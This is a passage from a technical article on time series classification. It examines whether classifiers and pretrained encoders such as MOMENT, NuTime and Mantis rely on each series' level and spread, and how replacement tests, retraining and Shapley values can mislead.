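| SemgHandMovementCh2 | 70.4% | 54.2% |
| InsectEPGSmallTrain | 100% | 94.8% |
| InsectEPGRegularTrain | 100% | 99.6% |
| GunPointOldVersusYoung | 100% | 99.7% |
| EthanolLevel | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| PigArtPressure | 98.1% | 100% |
| Rock | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| PLAID | 48.4% | 90.9% |

Differences of a point or less may be luck, because Karim and colleagues report the best models they found and appear to have chosen them using the test sets.

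They also report a p-value of about one in two million from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses. Their accuracies don't support such a small value. On the 40 datasets, the test gives roughly 0.002 for LSTM-FCN and 0.3 for ALSTM-FCN, and adding the remaining three datasets couldn't lower either value to the one reported. ALSTM-FCN's error rate divided by the number of classes, averaged over all the datasets, was 0.0242 under both normalisations. The comparison is therefore decent evidence of a difference for LSTM-FCN and hardly any for ALSTM-FCN.

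### A gain can come from easier training

If a network does better with dataset-wide normalisation, the level or spread of the series may have helped it tell the classes apart. But normalisation also affects how well a network learns, even when it removes no useful information.

Suppose 90 series have a spread of 0.1, ten have a spread of 10, and all have a level of 0. The whole dataset then has a standard deviation of 3.16, so dataset-wide normalisation gives the 90 series a spread of 0.03 and the other ten a spread of 3.16. The 90 series keep their shapes, but the other ten have far more influence on the network's weight updates during training, so the network may never learn to respond to the shapes of the 90. Normalising each series separately gives them all a spread of 1.

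Something like this may have happened on PLAID, a set of recordings from electrical appliances, where separate normalisation nearly doubled LSTM-FCN's accuracy. Padding is another possible cause, because Karim and colleagues added zeros to the end of shorter series to make all series in a dataset equally long. If they did this after normalising, a zero represented the series' own average when each series was normalised separately, and the dataset's average when the whole dataset was normalised together.

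Training effects can also be large when the information stays the same. In *Be Wary of Your Time Series Preprocessing*, Ennadir, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four networks on nine datasets whose series have several channels, or measurements taken at once. They ran every combination five times. On EthanolConcentration, which has four classes, the TimesNet network averaged about 43% without normalisation and 30.5% with "global" normalisation. If "global" means one shift and one scale for the whole dataset, both versions contain the same information and the 12-point gap comes from training alone. The paper doesn't define "global" precisely enough to be certain that it means this.

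*A Simple State Space Model Excels at Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2026) reports that adding a normalisation layer inside a network improved results on 27 of 29 datasets. On the two datasets whose training it describes in detail, the network learnt faster with the layer and reached a higher accuracy on the training data. This confirms that normalisation can change how well a network fits its training data, although normalising inside a network is not the same as normalising the input.

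Ennadir and colleagues also offer a mathematical account. Dividing two series by a spread of v divides the difference between them by v, so one channel with a very large spread can shrink the differences in all the others when they share a single v. But the proof uses the same mean and spread for both series, even for per-series normalisation. In practice, each series would have its own mean and spread, and removing them destroys information. The theory therefore covers the effect of scale but not the loss of level and spread.

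### A drop that recurs across networks

When very different networks all lose accuracy on the same dataset, training effects are a less likely explanation. On JapaneseVowels, which has 12 channels and nine classes, Ennadir and colleagues got accuracies between 95.7% and 97.8% from four networks with global normalisation. Normalising each channel of each series separately reduced them to between 70.4% and 79.8%. Each network lost at least 18 points on this dataset, and none lost more than 5 on any of the other eight. The level or spread of the channels almost certainly helps to separate the classes in JapaneseVowels.

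An average over many datasets can hide such a case. In *FIC-TSC*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested per-series normalisation with another network on ten datasets, including the nine above. Average accuracy fell slightly, but the difference was not significant (signed-rank test, p = 0.889). They suggest that normalisation helps by bringing the training and test data closer together but hurts by bringing the classes closer together, and conclude that it does not help classification. The test can't rule out a large effect on one dataset, though, because it uses only the sign and rank of each difference. If the largest difference were a loss of 20 points, it would count the same as if it were a loss of 6.

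A better experiment would z-normalise each series and give the network its original level and spread as two extra inputs. If this restored the lost accuracy, the network had been missing that information. If accuracy stayed low, a training effect would be more likely. As a control, we could supply the level and spread of a randomly chosen series instead, which should not restore accuracy.

### Unchanged accuracy and substitute clues

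A nearly unchanged accuracy doesn't show whether a network relied on global statistics either. The mean and standard deviation alone classify GunPointOldVersusYoung and InsectEPGRegularTrain perfectly, yet LSTM-FCN lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy when retrained without them. The shapes of the series are evidently almost enough by themselves, so the accuracies can't show which information the network used when it had both.

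On InsectEPGSmallTrain, which has fewer training series, accuracy fell by 5.2 points. Perhaps a network needs more examples to learn the shape of a feeding pattern than to learn a typical voltage.

Accuracy also stays the same if the data were already normalised. This explains why, on UWaveGestureLibrary, each of the four networks trained by Ennadir and colleagues had the same accuracy to two decimal places with per-series, global and no normalisation. Lima and Souza avoided this problem in *A Large Comparison of Normalization Methods on Time Series* (2023) by selecting only non-normalised data, including older, raw versions of archive datasets.

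### Removing pixels and retraining

Researchers have had a similar debate about image classifiers. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tests whether methods that rank pixels by importance rank them correctly. Its procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), replaces the top-ranked pixels with an average colour in every training and test image, then trains networks from scratch and measures how far accuracy falls.

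"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" shows how much retraining matters by replacing 90% of the pixels in images at random. A network trained on normal images fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%, while networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained enough information to identify most of the images, and most of the drop without retraining occurred because the altered images were unlike the training images. Randomly shifting the level of a time series may similarly make a classifier fail even though the shape still identifies the class.

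Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the original one. If accuracy stays the same, the removed pixels may have been irrelevant, or other pixels may contain the same information. They suggest removing more and more pixels until accuracy drops sharply, which would reveal such duplicates. The mean and variance are only two properties, so a tester would have to go on to remove others, such as the maximum value.

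Their artificial dataset shows how retraining can hide what the original model does. Each data point has 16 features. All of them contain a large shared disturbance, and four also contain a faint signal that determines the class. In simplified form, one feature might be signal + disturbance and another just the disturbance. A linear model can subtract the second from the first to isolate the signal. If we replace the second feature with its average, the subtraction fails and the model does badly. A retrained model can instead remove the disturbance by combining the four features that contain the signal.

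Hooker and colleagues count the drop in accuracy without retraining as an error, because the removed features contain no information about the class by themselves. That is reasonable if the aim is to find informative features. But we are testing what the original model relied on, and it did rely on these features. The drop correctly shows this, while the retrained model's steady accuracy is misleading.

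*GANMEX* (2020) makes much the same objection, that ROAR measures a series of retrained models and so shows more about which features matter in the dataset than about how one particular model works. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR also favours blurry importance maps. This criticism doesn't apply to level and spread, because z-normalisation doesn't rank pixels.

Replacement and retraining test different things, so it helps to do both. The table applies when the replacement values come from series of another class and values from the same class leave the predictions unchanged.

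| Replacement changes predictions | Accuracy after retraining | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Falls | The original classifier uses level, spread or something tied to them, and the new one has no full substitute |
| Yes | Stays the same | The original classifier uses them, but the new one has found a substitute |
| No | Falls | Normalising probably made training harder, for instance by amplifying noise in flat series |
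| No | Stays the same | Other clues are enough for both classifiers, though the original may still give level and spread some weight |

### Other global statistics that survive

One possible substitute is another statistic of the whole series, since z-normalisation fixes only the mean and the standard deviation. Consider the series 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1 after z-normalisation:

| Quantity | −1, 1, −1, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
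|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 | 0 |
| Spread | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 0 | −0.58 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1.73 |
| Skewness | 0 | 1.15 |

A classifier could separate these series by checking whether any reading exceeds 1.5, without learning anything about their order.

Henderson and Fulcher used z-normalised data from 124 datasets, splitting each dataset into training and test series 30 times. They trained a logistic regression classifier on each of six feature collections, the largest of which was tsfresh, with 783 features. The collections performed similarly, with no significant difference in 85.3% of pairwise comparisons.

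The baseline of 101 quantiles beat all six on PigArtPressure, OliveOil, EthanolLevel and Meat, four of the 124 datasets. On PigArtPressure, its accuracy was 2.92 standard deviations above the average for the six. Four datasets is not many, but the baseline only had to match a more elaborate collection to show that order-free information is useful.

Two of the four datasets also appear in the LSTM-FCN comparison. Separate normalisation did not change LSTM-FCN's accuracy on EthanolLevel, and raised it from 98.1% to 100% on PigArtPressure. The network may not have needed level and spread on these datasets because it could use the distribution of the readings. Nobody has checked whether it does, and it could have used the order of the readings instead.

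To test whether a network can classify series without any of these statistics, we could give every series the same set of values. We would replace the smallest reading in each series with the smallest value on a fixed list, the next smallest with the next value, and so on. All series would then have the same mean, variance, maximum and quantiles, so a retrained network could learn only from the order of the values. However, this method also changes the relative heights of peaks and enlarges small wobbles in nearly flat stretches. If accuracy fell, these distortions might be responsible instead of the missing statistics.

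## Pretrained models that normalise each series before reading it

The networks in the previous section learnt from one dataset at a time. A pretrained model first learns from a large mixture of series, usually without class labels, and is then adapted to a particular task. The mixture is a problem because its series have different units and scales. *NuTime* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2023) contrasts temperatures, which usually lie between −30 and 30 degrees Celsius, with altitudes, which run to thousands of metres. A common solution is to z-normalise every series inside the model, which can determine the result of a replacement test in advance.

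### Why the output cannot change

Suppose a model z-normalises a series and passes only the result, z, to its later layers. A replacement with level a and positive spread b then has no effect:

1. The replacement turns the series into a + b × z.
2. Because z has level 0 and spread 1, the new series has level a and spread b.
3. Normalising the new series gives (a + b × z − a) / b = z, so the later layers receive the same input and produce the same output.

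The spread has to be positive because a negative b would turn the series upside down. The model gives the same output for all four versions of the series in the statistics mapping, so the Shapley values of level and spread are both zero, whatever the series and the replacement values. Further training can't change this, since it only adjusts the layers after the normalisation. Running the test may still reveal a programming error.

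Code departs slightly from the proof because programmers add a small constant, ε, to avoid dividing by zero. The formula in *How Much Can Time-related Features Enhance Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) divides by √(spread² + ε), while the one in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) divides by spread + ε. Level still has no effect, because subtracting the mean removes any shift, but spread now has some effect. Suppose ε is 0.00001 and a voltage recording has a spread of 1 volt. Both formulas give it a normalised spread of almost 1. If the same recording is stored in kilovolts, its spread is 0.001, and the normalised spread is 0.99 with the second formula but only 0.30 with the first.

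Padding can break the invariance too. If a program puts four zeros in front of 2, 4, 4, 6 and then normalises all eight values, the first real reading becomes 0, whereas the same steps turn the first real reading of 6, 10, 10, 14 into 0.19. To avoid this, the program has to leave the padding out when it calculates the mean and spread.

Normalising short windows instead of the whole series doesn't break the invariance by itself, because a replacement shifts and rescales every window in the same way. But it makes ε more important, since a series with a large spread can contain windows that are almost flat.

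If the model normalises each channel of a multi-channel series separately, the proof applies to each one, even when the tester gives every channel different replacement values. But if it uses one mean and one spread for all the channels, raising the level of a single channel can change the output.

### Reversible instance normalisation

A widely used version of this first step is reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), which Taesung Kim and colleagues published in 2022 for forecasting. RevIN normalises the past readings before the network makes a forecast, then multiplies the forecast by the original spread and adds the original level.

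Suppose the network predicts a normalised value of 0.5 for the series 2, 4, 4, 6, which has mean 4 and standard deviation 1.41. The forecast is 4 + 0.5 × 1.41 = 4.71. The series 6, 10, 10, 14 is identical after normalisation, so the network again predicts 0.5, but the forecast is 10 + 0.5 × 2.83 = 11.41. The forecast therefore depends on the mean and standard deviation, although the network never receives them.

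RevIN's second step restores the series' original level and spread to the model's output. A classifier has no use for this step, because class probabilities are not in the units of the series. Despite the name "reversible", a classifier that uses RevIN loses each series' level and spread unless its designers supply them another way.

The full version of RevIN also shifts and rescales the normalised series by learned amounts. These amounts don't depend on the individual series, so they don't restore its level or spread. *How Much Can Time-related Features Enhance Time Series Forecasting?* leaves them out, citing evidence that forecasts are about as good without them. In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) report that several components of RevIN are redundant or even harmful, but both papers are about forecasting, not classification.

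### MOMENT and vertically shifted waves

*MOMENT* (Goswami, Szafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a family of models pretrained to fill in hidden stretches of time series. The models apply RevIN to each channel separately, then cut the normalised series into 64 patches of eight readings. They pad shorter series with zeros on the left but normalise using only the observed readings, so the padding does not affect the mean and variance if the program marks it correctly.

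Goswami and colleagues used MOMENT, without further training, to turn each series into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then fitted a support vector machine to classify the embeddings. Its accuracy averaged 79.4% on 91 datasets from the UCR archive. The support vector machine received only the embeddings, so level and spread can't have contributed to this accuracy, except through the effect of ε.

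Goswami and colleagues also tested which properties of a series affect MOMENT's embeddings by generating sine waves, varying one property at a time and plotting the embeddings in two dimensions. They report that MOMENT captures changes in trend, amplitude, frequency and phase, but cannot distinguish series that differ only by a vertical shift, because it normalises each one first.

The proof predicts the result for vertical shifts, but the result for amplitude is surprising. Doubling a pure sine wave doubles its spread, and normalisation should undo that. Perhaps the waves also contained something that stayed the same size, such as noise or a trend. Doubling the wave would then change its share of the total, and so the shape of the series. Or the cause may be ε, which leaves tiny differences between waves of different amplitude but none between shifted waves. A plot that stretches its axes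 to fit the points could make such differences look large. Measuring the distances between the embeddings would help decide between these explanations.

### NuTime

Lin and colleagues object that normalising each series separately removes information a model may need. Their model, NuTime, cuts a series into windows of 16 readings and gives the network the normalised shape of each window together with its mean and standard deviation.

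A network can compute the level and spread of the whole series from these numbers. If we cut 2, 4, 4, 6 into two windows, their means are 3 and 5 and their spreads are both 1. The level of the whole series is the average of the two means, 4. Its variance is the average variance within the windows plus the variance of their means, 1 + 1 = 2.

A mean might be 0.001 in one series and 10,000 in another, which is hard for a network to handle. NuTime therefore converts each mean and standard deviation at nine scales, from 0.0001 to 10,000. In simplified form, a value x at scale k becomes x / √(x² + k²). At scale 1, the values 100 and 200 both become almost exactly 1, but at scale 100 they become 0.71 and 0.89. NuTime then averages the results, with the most weight on scales close to x.

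Lin and colleagues compared several ways of preparing the input on all 128 datasets in the UCR archive. For each one, they pretrained a network and then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on the dataset in question.

| Input to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each series z-normalised | 79.97% |
| Dataset-wide normalisation | 80.88% |
| Raw values | 82.02% |
| Each series z-normalised, with its level and spread as extra inputs | 83.3% |
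| Each window normalised, with its mean and spread (NuTime) | 86.87% |

The fourth row resembles the experiment suggested earlier to test whether a network is less accurate because normalisation removes the level and spread. Supplying them raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. But no control gave the network the level and spread of a randomly chosen series, so some of the gain may come from the extra inputs making training easier.

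The size of the gain is a reason to suspect this. The two extra inputs can't help on correctly z-normalised datasets. If the whole gain came from the 43 newer datasets, it would average about 10 points per dataset. On 40 of those datasets, LSTM-FCN's median gain from keeping differences in level and spread was only 0.9 points, though a few very large gains could raise the average far above the median.

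The further 3.6-point difference between the last two rows is weak evidence about the role of global statistics. Even in z-normalised data, the means of successive windows show how a series rises and falls, which is part of its shape.

### Mantis and MantisV2

*Mantis* (Feofanov, Wen and colleagues, 2025) combines both approaches. It z-normalises the whole series and extracts patterns from it and from the differences between neighbouring readings. It also divides the raw series into 32 patches and passes on the mean and standard deviation of each, encoded as in NuTime. *MantisV2* (Feofanov, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps this separate route for the statistics in a smaller model pretrained entirely on artificial series.

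Both papers describe an experiment in which the researchers pretrained the model again with parts left out. They report that including the patch statistics improved average accuracy on the UCR archive, but they plot the accuracies without giving the numbers, so the size of the gain is unclear.

In *Mantis*, Feofanov and colleagues also report a simpler experiment that added statistics to the catch22 features. Adding the global mean and standard deviation improved average accuracy by 0.75%, while adding the means and standard deviations of eight patches improved it by 3.58%. Most of the benefit of patch statistics therefore seems to come from how they vary along the series rather than from overall level and spread. The 0.75% is again an average that includes many z-normalised datasets, where global statistics can't help.

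Results on JapaneseVowels hint more strongly that the patch statistics matter. The four networks that Ennadir and colleagues trained on this dataset reached at most 79.8% with each channel of each series normalised separately. Mantis also normalises each channel separately, yet it reached 98.1% after fine-tuning. The patch statistics may have supplied the information that normalisation removed. But the comparison isn't conclusive, because Mantis is a different network and its pretraining included the training series of this dataset.

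Access to level and spread doesn't guarantee a better result on average. Feofanov and colleagues compared three encoders on 159 datasets without fine-tuning them. Mantis beat NuTime by 1.77% and MOMENT by 1.53%, so MOMENT did slightly better than NuTime even though it discards both statistics. However, MOMENT also has 385 million parameters, compared with about 2 million for NuTime.

### What a replacement can show when the statistics have their own route

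These comparisons are between models trained with and without the statistics, so they do not show whether a finished classifier built on NuTime or Mantis uses the statistics it receives. A replacement test could help answer that.

The design of these models makes the result easier to interpret than usual. In NuTime, a replacement changes only the means and standard deviations and, apart from the effect of ε, leaves the normalised shape of every window the same. In Mantis, it changes only the 32 means and 32 standard deviations, provided that the model calculates the differences between readings after normalising the series. Any change in the output must then come from the change in these statistics.

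A classifier may still use the route even if a replacement doesn't change its output. A replacement moves all the patch means together and keeps their pattern of rises and falls, so the classifier could rely on this pattern while ignoring the overall level. To check, we could intervene inside the model and set every patch mean to the mean of the whole series, and every patch standard deviation to the standard deviation of the whole series. This removes the pattern but keeps the overall level and spread. If the intervention changes the output but the replacement didn't, the classifier uses the route for information about shape.

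### The encoder and the classifier on top

An encoder may respond to level while the classifier fitted to its embeddings does not. Feofanov and colleagues trained Mantis to give similar embeddings to two random crops of the same series and different embeddings to crops of different series. Each crop kept at least 80% of the readings, so two crops of one series usually have similar levels. Encoding level is therefore an easy way to do well in this training, and the embeddings may well reflect it strongly.

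In many of their experiments, they then fitted a random forest, a collection of decision trees that compare individual numbers in the embedding with cut-offs. If the numbers that respond to level don't help separate a dataset's classes, the trees may hardly use them, and a replacement would then change the embedding but not the prediction.

A tester should therefore record both the embeddings and the output probabilities. The distance between the embeddings before and after a replacement shows how sensitive the encoder is, and we can compare it with the usual distance between two series of the same class. Changes in the output probabilities show whether the complete classifier is sensitive. The donor test described earlier can then help show whether the classifier uses level and spread to tell the classes apart.

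Fine-tuning changes the encoder as well as the classifier, so a result for the original encoder doesn't carry over to a fine-tuned one. MOMENT is an exception because it normalises each series before any step that fine-tuning adjusts. But even with MOMENT, the classifier can use the mean and spread of the raw series if someone adds them to the embedding before fitting it.

### Where to alter the series

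Before a series reaches the encoder, a program usually loads it, perhaps normalises it, and stretches or pads it to a fixed length. The effect of replacing the mean or variance depends on which of these steps come before the replacement.

| Point at which the tester alters the series | What the result applies to |
|---|---|
| Before any preparation | The whole system as people use it |
| After the loading program has normalised it | The pretrained model and classifier, without the loading program |
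| After the model's own normalisation | Only the later layers, on inputs that the complete model would never give them |

It is normally best to replace the mean and variance in the raw series, before any preprocessing. If the loading program z-normalises every series before passing it to Mantis, the replacement won't change the output. That result is correct for the whole system, which doesn't use the original mean and variance, even though Mantis itself can use these statistics. Replacing them after z-normalisation may change the output, but this only shows what would happen if someone removed the normalisation.

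The last row of the table is the most misleading. If we give MOMENT's later layers a series with a level of 5, their output will probably change, but the complete model never passes them such a series.

Many programs also compute the embeddings once and store them to save time. After altering a series, the tester must rerun the encoder, because the stored embedding was computed from the original series. The classifier on top should stay fixed, since refitting it to the altered series would turn the replacement test into a retraining experiment.

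## Replaced series unlike the training data

Altering the raw series can produce one that no sensor would ever record. Suppose a runner's heart rate over five minutes, in beats per minute, is 150, 150, 150, 150, 100, with the drop coming when the runner stops. The level is 140 and the spread is 20. We take the replacement values from another recording, of an athlete who lies still for four minutes and then sprints: 40, 40, 40, 40, 140. Its level is 60 and its spread is 40. (The heart rates and limits in this section are invented.)

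| Level | Spread | Series |
|---|---|---|
| Own (140) | Own (20) | 150, 150, 150, 150, 100 |
| Replaced (60) | Own (20) | 70, 70, 70, 70, 20 |
| Own (140) | Replaced (40) | 160, 160, 160, 160, 60 |
| Replaced (60) | Replaced (40) | 80, 80, 80, 80, −20 |

The last version contains a negative heart rate, although both replacement values come from the same plausible recording. The runner's lowest reading is 2 spreads below the level, whereas the athlete's lowest readings are only half a spread below it. The runner's lowest reading therefore stays above zero only if the new level is more than twice the new spread.

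A series can also be unrealistic even if every reading in it is possible. With a level of 60 and a spread of 10, the runner's series becomes 65, 65, 65, 65, 40. A resting athlete might have any of these heart rates, but the sudden drop is characteristic of someone who has just stopped running. The training data may contain no series with this shape at this level.

The classifier still gives an output for such a series, but that output can be misleading. Suppose a program reports "recovering" if the last reading is lower than the first, but deletes negative readings as sensor errors before comparing them. It reports "recovering" for the first three versions in the table. In the fourth, it deletes the −20, which removes the drop and changes the output. Level and spread each get a share of 0.5, although neither affects the program's output on any real recording.

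A trained network may have no such cleaning step, but it also has to extrapolate, that is, to apply what it has learnt to inputs unlike its training examples.

### Evidence from shuffled features

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) examined this problem for tabular data. (Giles Hooker is not the Hooker of the pixel-removal benchmark.) A common way to measure a column's importance is to shuffle its values between rows and see how much worse the trained model's predictions become. If two columns are correlated, shuffling one of them creates combinations that never occur, such as pregnant men in a table with columns for sex and pregnancy.

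Replacing only the mean of a series also makes it unlike the training data if mean and variance are correlated in that data, for example because stronger signals fluctuate more.

In their main simulation, Hooker and Mentch generated an outcome from ten features with known weights. Five features had a weight of 1, and one of the others had a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. They then gave two of the five equally weighted features a correlation of 0.9. The random forests and neural networks ranked these two above the other three, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still ranked all the features correctly.

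Correlation alone therefore does not cause the error. The true relationship in this simulation was linear, so a linear model extrapolated it correctly, but the more flexible models did not.

A second simulation shows how the error arises in a random forest. The outcome depended only on the first of two features, plus a little noise, and the features again had a correlation of 0.9. Each tree in a forest divides the possible inputs into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training examples in each box. An input with a high first feature and a low second feature has no training examples nearby, so its box may contain examples where both features are high or examples where both are low. The prediction therefore varies with the second feature, which has no effect on the true outcome.

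Neural networks extrapolated less consistently. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on such data, predictions differed much more between networks far from the training examples than near them.

In a variant of the main simulation, more training data removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the flaws of unrestricted shuffling to extrapolation.

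### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

The same problem arises with Shapley values, because switching off a feature means replacing its values. An interventional calculation draws the replacements regardless of the features that remain on, while a conditional one draws only values that occur together with those of the remaining features. The statistics mapping is interventional because it can give a series a new level whatever its spread and shape.

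Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between conditional and interventional Shapley values a catch-22. Interventional values depend on how the model behaves outside the data. If a model's third input is always the product of the first two, changing the third alone creates an input that breaks this rule. They also cite work showing that someone can exploit this with a model that discriminates illegally on real cases but behaves differently on the unrealistic ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so that its explanations look fair.

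*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) makes the same objection to splicing data points together, which it considers justified only if all the features are independent. To stay within the range of realistic data, it proposes training either a generative model to fill in plausible values for the missing features or a model to estimate the required average outputs directly.

Conditional values require a model of how the features are related, and that model may be wrong. A strict conditional calculation would be especially hard for the statistics mapping, because the mapping always keeps the original shape. We would need real series with the same shape but different levels, and most datasets contain few of these.

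Conditional values also depend on which features the tester lists, as Kumar and colleagues show by adding an exact copy of a feature. Suppose level and spread are each high in half the series, independently of each other, and a classifier outputs 1 if both are high and 0 otherwise. For a series where both are high, the output is 0.75 above the average of 0.25, and level and spread get 0.375 each. If we also list the variance, which adds no information to the spread, level's share rises to 0.417 and spread and variance get 0.167 each, even though the classifier is the same.

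### An example where the two answers differ

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends the interventional calculation. It distinguishes the properties of a real object from the numbers entered into a program. Heart rate and its variability may be linked in the body, but we can enter any combination of the two into the program. To find out which inputs the program's output depends on, we should therefore change some inputs and leave the others alone.

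Their simplest example has two features that are each 0 or 1 and always equal, and a program that returns the first and ignores the second. Here the first feature is level and the second is spread, with 0 for low and 1 for high. Both are low in half the series and high in the other half. The table gives the average output when we explain a series where both are high.

| Features switched on | Conditional | Interventional |
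|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Level only | 1 | 1 |
| Spread only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Share of level | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Share of spread | 0.25 | 0 |

Of the four average outputs, only the one with spread alone switched on differs between the columns, and that difference changes both shares. When the spread is high, the level must be high too, so the conditional average is 1. The interventional calculation holds the spread high but draws the level independently, so the level is low half the time and the average is 0.5. Spread therefore gets a conditional share of 0.25 even though the program never reads it.

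Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when the goal is to test what a classifier depends on. The conditional share measures how much we can learn about the output from the spread, not how much the classifier depends on the spread. They also point out that the inventors of Kernel SHAP meant to calculate conditional averages and used interventional ones only as an approximation. They think the inventors should have aimed for interventional averages from the start.

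Extrapolation is still a problem despite their argument. The program in the example returns the level for every possible input, so we can trust its answer for a low level with a high spread. A random forest trained on the same kind of data might follow the level on all real series and respond to spread only on unrealistic ones. The interventional test would then correctly show that the forest's output can depend on spread, but give the wrong impression of how the forest classifies real series.

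In this example, a program that reads only the level and one that reads only the spread give the same output for every series in the dataset. To distinguish them, we have to try combinations of level and spread that the dataset doesn't contain.

Combinations of mean and variance that are absent from the training data may still occur in future. If a sensor's zero point drifts, the mean changes while the variance stays the same, and the owner needs to know how the classifier responds. Extrapolation is a problem when the test is meant to explain past predictions, but much less so when it imitates a fault that may happen.

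*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, using knowledge of real-world causes so that changing one feature also changes the features it affects. For example, exercise that raises a person's average heart rate may also change its spread. The method separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features. This helps explain how exercise affects the prediction, but the indirect effect doesn't show whether the classifier uses the spread.

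### Replacement values that favour one class

Even a realistic replacement value can mislead, because the classifier may treat it as evidence for a class. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss their void information assumption. Experiments on single readings suggest the effect can be large.

In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on four datasets from the UCR archive. They used five methods to rank the readings of each series by importance, then replaced up to half of them with values such as zeros or random noise. In one run they started with the readings ranked most important, and in another with those ranked least important. If the ranking is good, the first run should reduce the probability of the predicted class much more than the second. The average difference between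 the two runs is the degradation score, which ranges from −1 to 1.

On the FordA dataset, one combination of network and ranking method had an average score of 0.205 when zeros replaced the readings. Baer and colleagues then subtracted half the difference between the two classes' scores, which left −0.001. Because they used equal numbers of series from each class, these figures imply scores of about 0.41 for one class and zero for the other.

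The replacement value also affected the score. With the same network and ranking method on FordB, replacing readings with 0.5 gave an adjusted score of 0.039, while replacing them with −1 gave −0.076. When two classes are equally represented, the adjusted score equals the lower of the two class scores. So for one class, using −1 did more damage when the supposedly unimportant readings were replaced first than when the supposedly important ones were.

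Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks learnt to associate certain values with certain classes. If a network associates zero with class A, putting zeros into a class A series may strengthen the prediction instead of weakening it. They did not test this explanation directly.

Their follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), used eight generated datasets of noisy series, each with a distinctive stretch, such as a temporary rise in level, at a known position. The classes differed only in the height or length of this stretch. The rankings located this stretch better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, so the class differences can't come only from the replacement values. But the degradation scores were better for class 0 in six datasets. The correlation between the two measures, calculated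 separately for each class and dataset, never exceeded 0.291.

These studies replaced individual readings and judged rankings, so their numbers don't apply to replacements of level and spread, though the same mechanism easily could. If a classifier treats a low spread as a sign of rest, giving every series a low spread will change many predictions for runners and few for people at rest. An average over both classes would hide this difference, so results need to be reported separately for each class.

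### No natural value for "absent"

Rezaei and Liu (2024) argue in *Explanation Space* that no value generally means "nothing here" in time series, so choosing a neutral replacement value may not avoid this problem. In raw electricity data, zero may mean that an appliance is off, but z-normalisation changes its meaning. If an appliance draws 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1,000 watts, the normalised readings are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 2. "Off" is now −0.5, and zero stands for 200 watts, which the appliance never draws.

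Their remedy for such data is to shift each series so that its lowest reading is zero and store the old minimum as an extra number. An explanation method can then treat zero as "off", while the program restores the original values before running the classifier. For heartbeats and movements, they suggest using the differences between successive readings, so that zero means no change.

Neither remedy provides a neutral level. The first moves the information about level into the stored minimum, so changing that number shifts the whole series. Rezaei and Liu report leaving the minimum out of their results because most explanation methods gave it a very large share of the attribution. Anyone testing for global statistics would want to keep it, because changing it is a crude way to replace the level. But many of their datasets came from the UCR archive, where z-normalisation is common, so the large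 shares may reflect the classifiers' sensitivity to unfamiliar levels rather than their use of level.

Spread has no neutral value either. Even a spread of zero can be informative, since in a heart recording it could mean a disconnected sensor or a patient whose heart has stopped.

### Precautions and their costs

Taking the new level and spread from the same real series guarantees that the pair occurs in the data, but the pair may still not suit the shape, as the heart rate of −20 shows. This approach also helps only when we replace both. To measure how much the classifier relies on each, we have to run the two mixed versions, which combine one series' level with another's spread. When replacing only the level, we could choose donors whose spread is close to the original's. This leaves fewer donors, and none if level and spread always change together.

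Checking physical limits takes little computation, because the highest and lowest new readings depend only on the new level, the new spread and the extremes of the shape. With the athlete's values, the runner's lowest new reading is 60 + 40 × (−2) = −20, so the replacement fails. Rejecting such a series is better than raising the −20 to 0, which would change the level from the intended 60 to 64 and the spread from 40 to 32. But rejection removes series with deep troughs or high peaks more often than others, so the remaining results may not represent the whole dataset. The tester should report how many series failed.

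A same-class control, like the 2003 donors proposed for the GunPoint recordings, helps separate the effect of class information from the effect of disturbing the series. timeXplain's class splitting already calculates the shares for the series' own class, so a tester can use them as the control instead of averaging them with the rest. Without class splitting, the control roughly doubles the number of runs.

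Suppose the probability of the correct class falls by 0.40 on average with donors from the other class and by 0.15 with donors from the same class. The difference of 0.25 may not come entirely from class information, because donors from the other class can also produce series less like the training data. For example, runners' levels may differ from each other by only 10 beats but from those of resting people by 80. The same-class control then underestimates the effect of the disturbance.

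A fairer control moves the level equally far in the opposite direction. For a walker with a level of 100, we could compare the effect of replacing it with 70, which is typical of rest, and with 130. If only the change to 70 alters the prediction, the size of the shift alone can't explain the result. For the runner, an 80-beat shift in the opposite direction would require a level of 220, so physical limits may rule this control out.

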